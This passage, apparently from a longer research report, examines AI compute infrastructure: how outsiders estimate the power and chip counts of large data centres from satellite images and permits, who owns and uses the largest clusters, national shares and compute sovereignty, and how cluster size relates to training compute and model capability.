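The Bitcoin figure is a generous upper limit, because Bitcoin pays its participants directly and a training project would need some comparable reward. More participants also make DiLoCo less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that training with eight copies wastes a third of the computing, and a rough extrapolation to 10,000 copies suggests a run would need six times as much computing as a centralised one. Epoch AI concludes that internet-based training will probably not catch up this decade. That conclusion matters to governments because they can track a few huge sites far more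 easily than thousands of scattered machines.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating the model's attempts at tasks. A small group of chips can do this without exchanging anything with other groups. The group needs only a recent copy of the model and a way to send back the text it generates.

The generated answers take up little space. An answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token, so 100,000 answers come to 4 GB. A new copy of a 405-billion-parameter model is 810 GB, but it is sent in only one direction, and the sites don't have to average anything. They can keep generating answers while it arrives, because asynchronous reinforcement learning can use answers from a model that is two to five updates old.

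Generating attempts usually takes more chip time than learning from them, even though learning involves more arithmetic. The model produces answers one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. A company with several sites could therefore update the model in one tightly connected cluster and generate most of the attempts elsewhere.

Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training an existing 32-billion-parameter model over the internet, with the help of more than 800 machines. The machines generating answers used four times as much computing as those updating the model, partly because a filter discarded sets of answers that all had the same score, which the model cannot learn from. The company went back to a centralised cluster for the larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

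## Counting clusters from the outside

A company can hide what its chips are doing more easily than the building that houses them. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, a substation and long rows of cooling equipment, and its developer usually needs permits. Epoch AI combines this evidence to estimate the power and computing capacity of individual sites. Few operators publish full figures, so much of what outsiders know about the largest clusters comes from such estimates.

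### Finding a site and watching it grow

The researchers first hear of most sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. They find some by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while studying a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio. If they know only the county, they search free satellite images for newly cleared land and compare the buildings with ones they have already identified. They found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, this way.

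From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory, so the researchers look for three things together: cooling units with fans, on the roof or around the building; a row of backup generators; and a substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent and sharp enough to show when the land was cleared and when the roofs went on. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

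Permits can show what a developer plans to build. Backup generators burn diesel, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit. The permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often include blueprints and the owner's name. Generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak demand, but more and more of the largest AI sites have far less backup power than they use. Developers may also get permits well before they build. In March 2026, Mississippi's regulator permitted 41 permanent generators for xAI's Colossus 2, with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW. Cleanview, a company that tracks data-centre projects, found in mid-May that xAI had not yet installed any of them and was running the site on other turbines.

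A finished building may still be empty, so the researchers look for signs of use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes this process at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, China. In March 2026, one building had cooling towers but no visible water vapour above them, and a crane still stood over the roof. By May, cars were parked outside and some of the fans had coloured smears in the satellite image. Turning blades cause these smears because the satellite records different colours a fraction of a second apart, and the blades move in between. The researchers concluded that the building was operating.

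### From fans to megawatts

A site's cooling has to remove the heat from its computers, so cooling capacity is a guide to computing power. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans. It then uses two formulas:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

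**facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

The first formula divides by an overhead because the cooling also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the same ratio as PUE but is calculated from maximum power instead of energy used over a year. When they have no better evidence, the researchers assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

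One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the site gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, every three gallons per minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat:

**144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW**

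The two results differ by less than 1%. Both are design capacities, so they do not measure how much heat the towers were actually removing. The building's IT power would also be somewhat lower than 210.5 MW because of the cooling overhead.

### From megawatts to chips

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips it has installed. The researchers can then calculate the power directly, which is more reliable than counting fans:

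**IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14**

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. More often they know only the power and have to work backwards:

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × 1.14)**

The server overhead covers the CPUs, memory and other parts that share a server with the AI chips. The researchers take it from data sheets for Nvidia chips, and for other makes they replace the last two terms with a combined factor of 1.74. Finally, they divide the chips' total 8-bit performance by that of one H100 to get H100-equivalents.

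The first cluster at Colossus 2 is a useful test of these formulas. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, says in its stock-market filing that the cluster has about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) interprets this as server power, which gives 210 × 1.14 = 239 MW of IT power. Each processor counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster comes to 278,000 H100e.

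The number of chips can be estimated from the filing's power figure alone. A GB200 chip can draw 1,200 W, so 239 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) gives about 114,000 chips, 4% more than the company reported.

Chip names can cause a larger error. Nvidia also uses "GB200" for a unit that contains two GPUs, so the same phrase could mean twice as many chips. Here the power figure makes it fairly clear that the filing meant 110,000 GPUs, not 110,000 double units. With 220,000 GPUs, 210 MW would provide only 955 W for each GPU and its share of the rest of the server, which is less than the GPU alone can draw.

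The type of chip is often the weakest part of the estimate. If no source names it, the researchers look at which chips the company was buying and assume they went into service about three months after the sale. A wrong guess can greatly change the estimate of computing capacity while barely changing the estimate of power. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimated capacity of Huawei's site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, but its estimated power only from 199 to 197 MW. The earlier estimate was based on about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and the new one on fewer than 23,000, along with three other types, including Nvidia's H20.

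The researchers also estimate cost from power, at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. About two thirds of that cost is for servers and networks. Colossus 2 had an estimated 490 MW in early April 2026, which gives an estimated cost of $18.6 billion.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that OpenAI uses. Some were direct reports, and others came from the cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For the site's eight buildings, that gives a total of about 1.18 GW, compared with 1.11 GW using the lowest figure and 1.52 GW using the highest.

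Across all sites, Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 500 MW, that range is 357 to 700 MW. In January 2026, PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* gave the margin as slightly wider, at 66% to 150% of the estimate.

The cooling model looks more accurate than this at sites the researchers know more about, where its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. But they had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so it may do worse at new sites. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, although the researchers have not seen errors that large in practice.

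Misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook the coolers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW. They realised this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the coolers were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for the space they take up. A smaller error of the same kind might have looked plausible and gone unnoticed.

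The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. Such a building can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power. For now, a moderately large cluster would be easier to hide in a building like this than in one surrounded by chillers.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, also concludes that permits and company publications are not enough by themselves and that satellite images add an independent check. The study draws on Epoch AI's project, which its author worked on, so it is not a separate test of the method.

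### What share of the world's chips the count includes

Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15% of the world's AI computing capacity (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of world capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably small. The database concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when finished, though it includes smaller ones outside the United States.

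To calculate its coverage, Epoch AI needs a worldwide total, which it estimates by adding up each manufacturer's chip sales from financial reports and analysts' estimates. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of more than 15 million H100e, which would need over 10 GW of power. This count includes chips in small or secret sites that no satellite search would find, but it cannot show where the chips are, whether buyers have installed them yet, or how many work together in one cluster.

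The sales count and the site count are not fully independent. Epoch AI works out how many chips xAI owns by studying xAI's sites, and partly does the same for Amazon. To avoid circular reasoning, it estimates a site using only ownership data that didn't come from site studies.

Pilz and colleagues compiled their dataset of AI supercomputers from published information rather than satellite images. They found systems through automated Google searches, company announcements, the Top500 list of scientific supercomputers and a database of well-known AI models, then looked up the number and type of chips in each. The dataset contains 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and another 225 from before 2019. They estimate that it covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Coverage varies by company, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's.

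Those gaps matter a lot for totals but less for the growth of the leading systems, which tend to attract publicity. The dataset includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. To measure growth, Pilz and colleagues used only the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating. The performance of these systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, because the number of chips per system and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year. The performance of company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for systems owned by governments and universities.

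### How fast the largest sites are growing

More recent figures show faster growth. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that the record for IT power doubles every ten months. The world total of AI computing capacity, based on chip sales, also doubles every seven months, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work.

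| What is growing | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the top ten systems (Pilz and colleagues) | 2019 to early 2025 | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Power needs of the top ten systems (Pilz and colleagues) | 2019 to early 2025 | About a year | 2.0-fold |
| Record computing capacity at one site (Epoch AI) | Since August 2024 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Record IT power at one site (Epoch AI) | Since mid-2024 | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
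| World total from chip sales (Epoch AI) | Since 2022 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |

The growth rates for single-site records are calculated from the doubling times. The rows measure slightly different things, since Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit performance and ten systems at a time, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit performance and only the record holder, but they are fairly consistent. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and power only 2.3-fold, computing per watt must grow about 1.4-fold a year, which is close to the 1.34-fold growth that Pilz and colleagues measured.

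The largest site at any given time has held a roughly constant share of the world's AI computing capacity, because both have grown at about the same rate. In late 2025, the largest had the equivalent of 370,000 to 470,000 H100s, or about 3% of the 15 million worldwide.

Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, give a slower growth rate for the world total. They cite Epoch AI's figures of about 20 million AI chips in August 2026 and an expected doubling about every nine months. The difference may be partly due to the unit, because the number of chips grows more slowly than the number of H100-equivalents when new chips are faster than old ones.

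On 30 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data centers* listed 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. These were the five largest:

| Site | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e | 1,140 |
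| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e | 1,210 |

The names in brackets are the chips' owners, which are often not the companies that use the chips. New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by computing capacity, probably because Amazon's own chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's.

Three days earlier, on 27 November, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by power and Colossus 2, at 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e, first by computing capacity. SpaceX can hardly have added 300 MW in three days. The 946 MW figure dated from June, so the ranking was probably months out of date for that site. The order in the table is also uncertain. The power estimates could be off by a factor of up to 1.4, so New Carlisle could have between 740 and 1,450 MW, and Colossus 2 between 890 and 1,740 MW.

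Some past records are uncertain too. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 760,000 H100e, the record for late May. Prometheus was not in the top five on the 27 November list, although the fifth site had only 637,000 H100e. Epoch AI must have lowered its estimate by then, and by 30 November it had raised it again.

The largest planned site that Epoch AI lists is Fairwater Wisconsin, which it expects to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. If the record doubled every ten months from Colossus 2's current level, it would reach about 4 GW by then. Growth may therefore slow, or a developer may build a larger site that is not listed yet, because Epoch AI lists planned sites only after construction has started.

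### Announced and actual capacity

In January 2026, 24.kg reported Elon Musk's announcement that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale cluster for AI training and would reach 1.5 GW by April. Satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI now estimates that on 13 January the site had 239 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 278,000 H100s. With a peak PUE of 1.4, its facility power would have been about 335 MW. That estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about three for Musk's gigawatt claim to be true.

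Other evidence supports the lower figure. The article in 24.kg mentions seven gas turbines of 35 MW each, or 245 MW in total, and the site had no grid electricity. SpaceX's filing gives 210 MW for the first cluster and 220 MW for the second, which Epoch AI believes came into use around April. Epoch AI bases its current estimate on the filing, so the two are not independent, but the January cooling figure came from images.

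Musk may have been describing the finished project. Colossus 2 was to hold 550,000 GB200 and GB300 chips, which would need about 1.2 GW at the first cluster's power per chip. The estimates for later dates put IT power at 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June. Facility power would therefore have passed 1 GW in the spring, several months after the announcement, but IT power did not pass it until the second half of the year. In August, Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1.5 GW in early 2027.

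The June estimate also depended heavily on judgement. The filing implied 946 MW, while the visible cooling could support about 850 MW and the turbines about 900 MW. Epoch AI chose the highest of the three. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Colossus 2 might be more than 300 MW short of power, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*. If so, SpaceX could not run all the site's chips at full power at once.

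Outside forecasts can also be too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026 and Stargate Abilene to do so in July. Colossus 2 was two to four months late, and Abilene reached one gigawatt around 1 November, if each building uses the estimated 147 MW. The forecast for computing capacity was more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and its estimate at the end of November was 1.475 million. Forecasts for sites at an earlier stage can change more. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e.

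Satellite images are most conclusive when they show that nothing has been built. Fermi America raised $746 million from investors in 2025 for a campus in Amarillo, Texas, that it said would be the world's largest data centre. It planned to open the first million square feet by April 2026 and generate 1 GW by the end of the year. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) reports that the company's website described the first phase of construction as complete, while images from April showed cleared land and no buildings under construction. An outsider can check that claim without modelling the site's cooling. Estimates are less certain for a site like Colossus 2, where equipment arrives every month. An outsider can distinguish a third of a gigawatt from a full gigawatt there, but not 850 MW from 946 MW.

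## Who owns the clusters and where they stand

SpaceX, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft own the chips at the five largest sites, and the cost alone rules out most other buyers. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a typical frontier site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power: $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land, buildings and cooling. IT power is 1.14 times server power, so this is about $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26.3 billion for hardware. Epoch AI now uses a similar total of $38 billion.

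At that price, the 1,246 MW of Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion. The most expensive government systems that Pilz and colleagues found, Frontier and El Capitan in the United States, cost $600 million each, enough to buy about 16 MW at the same price.

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A company in that position has to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building. But in August, after studying Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

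### Chips, memory and packaging

Even buyers with enough money can be held back by the supply of chips. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Each one needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory on a base with very dense wiring. A shortage at any of these stages limits the number of finished chips.

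A newcomer also has to compete with very large customers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

More money could increase the supply of chips. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that a chip factory costs little compared with what buyers already spend on AI hardware, so Nvidia could afford to subsidise new ones. But factories take years to build and equip, so this would not help a company that wants chips next year.

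Pilz and colleagues estimate that the leading cluster in 2030 could use two million chips and that manufacturers might produce between 7.4 million and 144 million that year. The cluster would need between 1% and 27% of that output. Chip supply probably won't prevent the richest company from building it, but at the low end of the range there would be enough chips for only three clusters of that size.

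### From governments to companies

In 2019, governments owned most of the leading systems. The largest was Summit, a scientific machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Companies held less than 40% of the capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset that year. By March 2025 their share had risen to about 80%, or about 85% if the count includes shorter number formats, while the share of governments and universities had fallen from about 60% to 15%.

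The dataset's low coverage probably did not create this trend. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the real shift may have been larger. Universities can rent chips from cloud companies, but they usually cannot afford more than a few thousand at a time.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI figures based on chip sales. A press report on longform.social gives Epoch AI's estimates as just under 3.5 million H100e for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Google owns the most. If manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by then, the five companies' 71% share would be about 14 million, leaving roughly 5 million for Google.

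Epoch AI's 71% covers only five companies, while the 80% that Pilz and colleagues found covers all companies, so the difference between them is not a fall.

### Shares by country

The United States hosted about 75% of the capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in March 2025, and China about 15%. China's share had been about 20% in 2019 and about 40% in early 2022, but the dataset includes so few systems that the 2022 peak may not be real.

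Those percentages are based on 16-bit performance. Pilz and colleagues calculate H100-equivalents using the shortest number format each chip supports. By that measure, the systems in the United States total 850,000, those in China 110,000 and those in the European Union 50,000, which makes the American lead over China nearly eight to one instead of five to one.

A data centre in one country may be run by a company from another. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of these projects, but that 18% accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American-operated share of investment was 56%.

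| Source | American share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | 75% | Known AI supercomputers located in the United States, March 2025 |
| Synergy Research Group, cited by Richardson and colleagues | 54% | World computing capacity located in the United States |
| Epoch AI | 71% | AI chips that five American companies own, in any country, end of 2025 |
| Richardson and colleagues | 48% | Investment in data centres abroad that American companies operate |

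If the United States hosts 75% of capacity and US companies operate 48% of the rest, those companies control about 87% of the total. Using Synergy's 54% instead of 75% lowers the result to 76%. Both results are rough because Richardson and colleagues use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, stopped collecting data in 2024 and could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. They also had little information on projects in China.

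### Chip owners and compute users

The company that owns the chips at a site is often not the one that trains models on them. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed these owners and users:

| Site | Chip owner | Compute users |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI |
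| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta |
| Stargate UAE, not yet operating | G42 | OpenAI |

SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI, and Cursor makes programming tools. Colossus 1 was the largest system in the world in March 2025, and by June 2026 its owner was renting it to a competitor. Only Prometheus is used solely by its owner. The list does not give each company's portion of shared sites such as Colossus 2.

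OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the AI chip rental company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the chips it used.

A developer that belongs to a large chip owner does not get all of the owner's chips either. According to Epoch AI, Google rents out many of its chips and uses others for its own products, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use them. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI guesses that the laboratory had slightly under half of Google's capacity at the end of 2025. The same analysis suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e, out of about 16 million operating worldwide. A ranking of chip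 owners would therefore overstate Google DeepMind's resources and leave out most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

### China's largest sites

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives a rare view of what a large cluster of Chinese chips can do. Its first AI building began operating in June 2025 with about 19,000 H100e. By August 2026, two more buildings had brought the site to 81,000 H100e and 170 MW, according to Epoch AI. That was 7% of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2 in early November, and 5.5% of the higher estimate at the end of the month. The world's largest site had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, two years before Horinger reached that size.

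Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei is probably larger than Horinger. Epoch AI listed it at 130,000 H100 equivalents in June 2026. DeepSeek reportedly plans its own site at Ulanqab, which, like Horinger, is in Inner Mongolia.

Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2. Part of the gap is because only about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly in use. With every rack full, Horinger would have about 630, still only a little over half of Colossus 2's figure. A building that was under construction in August 2026 may have even less computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI expects it to add 135 MW in early 2028 but only 37,000 H100e, assuming it uses Huawei's Ascend 950 chips.

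#### A lasting gap in chips

Huawei's main constraint is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory is expected to widen from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives the difference in total computing produced:

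**2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220 times**

**2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times**

Even if Huawei halved the gap in two years, it would still produce only about 1% as much computing as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly claims that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking their circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip with this design is not due until 2030.

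Software is another weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

China's installed capacity is much larger than Huawei's output suggests, because Chinese companies also have imported chips and chips from other domestic makers. If China still has 15% of the world's capacity, its share of the 16 million H100e would be 2.4 million, more than Colossus 2 contains. These chips are spread over many owners and sites. A government determined to build one very large cluster could try to bring them together, but this would take them away from their current uses. Imports could also increase China's capacity quickly, which is why American export rules matter so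 much. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

#### A gap that may narrow

Chinese chips already run popular models for users and are starting to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this claim is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese hardware can support a large training run, though probably at a higher cost than Nvidia's.

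ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates construction costs for a 400 MW site at $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. The $1.6 billion saving is about 15% of the $10.5 billion that Epoch AI's model gives for computing hardware at a site of that size, so it could not make up for chips that are much less cost-effective.

Cheap electricity has a similar limit. If a Chinese site needs twice as much power for the same computing, its electricity has to be half the price to match an American site's bill. A plentiful supply may matter more than a low price, since American developers wait years for grid connections and a Chinese developer with less efficient chips could build more sites. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after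 2030 for this reason. The argument also requires China to master extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to make the most advanced chips. This is one person's forecast, and the production estimates for 2026 to 2028 are much stronger evidence that the gap will last at least through those years.

### The Gulf and the rest of the world

Stargate UAE was the largest planned site outside the United States in Epoch AI's June 2026 list. It belongs to the Abu Dhabi company G42 and will serve OpenAI. Epoch AI expected it to open with 250,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026 and reach 2 million by January 2028. The later figure would be more than any site has now, but Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana was on course for 3.7 million by the same date. G42 is also listed, with Anthropic, as a user of the Lake Mariner site in New York State.

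American suppliers have a lot of influence over these projects. The UAE excluded Chinese technology in return for access to Nvidia's and Microsoft's products, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Saudi Arabia, France and the United Kingdom are also investing in AI infrastructure, though Pilz and colleagues noted in 2025 that most such projects were small by American standards.

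A few other countries host large sites for foreign customers or operators. A data centre at Nusajaya in Malaysia had an estimated 280,000 H100e in April 2026, over three times as much as Horinger has now. At a site in Sines, Portugal, the cloud company Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them. Epoch AI expected the site to grow from 32,000 H100e to 470,000 by September 2027.

Most countries have no comparable clusters. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77% of the world's colocation capacity in June 2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. The Decoder describes a computer science professor in Argentina who works with outdated chips in a converted classroom, and Kenyan start-ups that rent foreign computers at night because it is cheaper.

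### Compute sovereignty

Many governments now want "compute sovereignty", which usually means secure access to AI computing that does not depend on another country's decisions. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, argue that the term combines three separate questions:

- **Territory:** how much AI computing capacity is in the country?
- **Ownership:** which countries do the companies that own the data centres come from?
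- **Chips:** which countries do the companies that supply the chips come from?

Researchers examined nine American, Chinese and European cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. The providers had 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres), of which 132 offered AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that those 132 regions were in 33 countries. The chips were suitable for training in 24 of the countries and only for inference in the other nine. Brazil was the only South American country with any of these regions, and South Africa was the only African one.

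The European Union looks strong by territory, with 27 AI regions to 26 in the United States and 22 in China. But European companies run only six of the 132 regions, while American companies run 87 and Chinese companies 39, so only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify as sovereign by ownership. Most countries depend on Nvidia for chips, including those with cloud companies of their own.

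The number of regions is a poor measure of their size. The European Union has one more region than the United States, but the United States has 17 times as much AI supercomputing capacity, according to Pilz and colleagues. The count also leaves out smaller local providers, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, and private clusters that don't sell cloud services.

Hawkins and colleagues do not recommend one form of sovereignty for every country, because each has drawbacks. For example, attracting foreign data centres can make supply more secure, but it uses local land, water and electricity and leaves ownership abroad.

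Richardson and colleagues also emphasise ownership. Both the United States and China have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad, so a data centre may be subject to the laws of both its host country and its operator's home country. Which government prevails depends on what each can enforce and whether the company cooperates.

Oxford researchers told Parliament that the United Kingdom hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026). If the world total is 16 million H100e, 0.1% is about 16,000 H100e, roughly the size of the cluster that trained Llama 3 405B. Foreign cloud companies run most of the UK's remaining capacity through their own control software and could make the servers unusable from abroad. The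 British government could send inspectors to such a site or cut off its power, but it might not be able to make the machines work.

The researchers propose that Britain take control of the computing it needs for critical national functions. For frontier models, they suggest a consortium with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. They cite a recent case in which American export controls forced Anthropic to temporarily suspend access to its newest models. Customers who depended on those models would not have been helped by a domestic data centre.

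Others doubt that countries need to own so much. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* argues that a country can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud. The World Bank stresses that computing is easy to trade across borders and advises governments to check whether a domestic data centre is worth its cost. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies what it depends on, uses several suppliers and adopts technical standards that make switching easier.

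Being able to switch suppliers protects a country much less if all the suppliers are subject to the same government. This is a serious weakness for the most advanced models, because Nvidia and most of the large cloud companies are based in the United States. For everyday services that run on older or smaller models, a country has more suppliers to choose from and less reason to build its own cluster.

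Technology companies also sell sovereignty. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* calls this "sovereignty as a service" and quotes the head of Nvidia as saying every country needs sovereign AI. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can give a country more control over its data and computing infrastructure, but often change its dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it. For instance, a government that buys Nvidia chips for a domestic operator no longer needs a foreign cloud company to run them, but it will need Nvidia again when it replaces them.

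## How far cluster size sets the pace of AI capabilities

Governments that want their own clusters and companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on them mostly believe that a bigger cluster allows more training compute, and that more training compute produces a more capable model. There is good evidence for both claims. Training compute has grown along with the clusters, and a larger run generally beats a smaller one that uses the same methods. But the best models have improved far more since 2023 than their training compute can explain, and the company with the largest site has rarely had the best model.

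### What more compute buys

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how a model's loss (its error in predicting unseen text) falls as training compute grows. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training in their study of DiLoCo works out at roughly

**loss ∝ compute^−0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 = 0.89**

The formula predicts that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%, provided the model and its training data grow together. In the paper's own runs, going from 2.4 billion to 10 billion parameters took about 17 times the compute and lowered the loss by 10%, a little less than the predicted 13%.

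Loss does not directly measure how well a model can write software or solve problems. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Epoch AI acknowledges that scores shift slightly as new results come in, and that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks.

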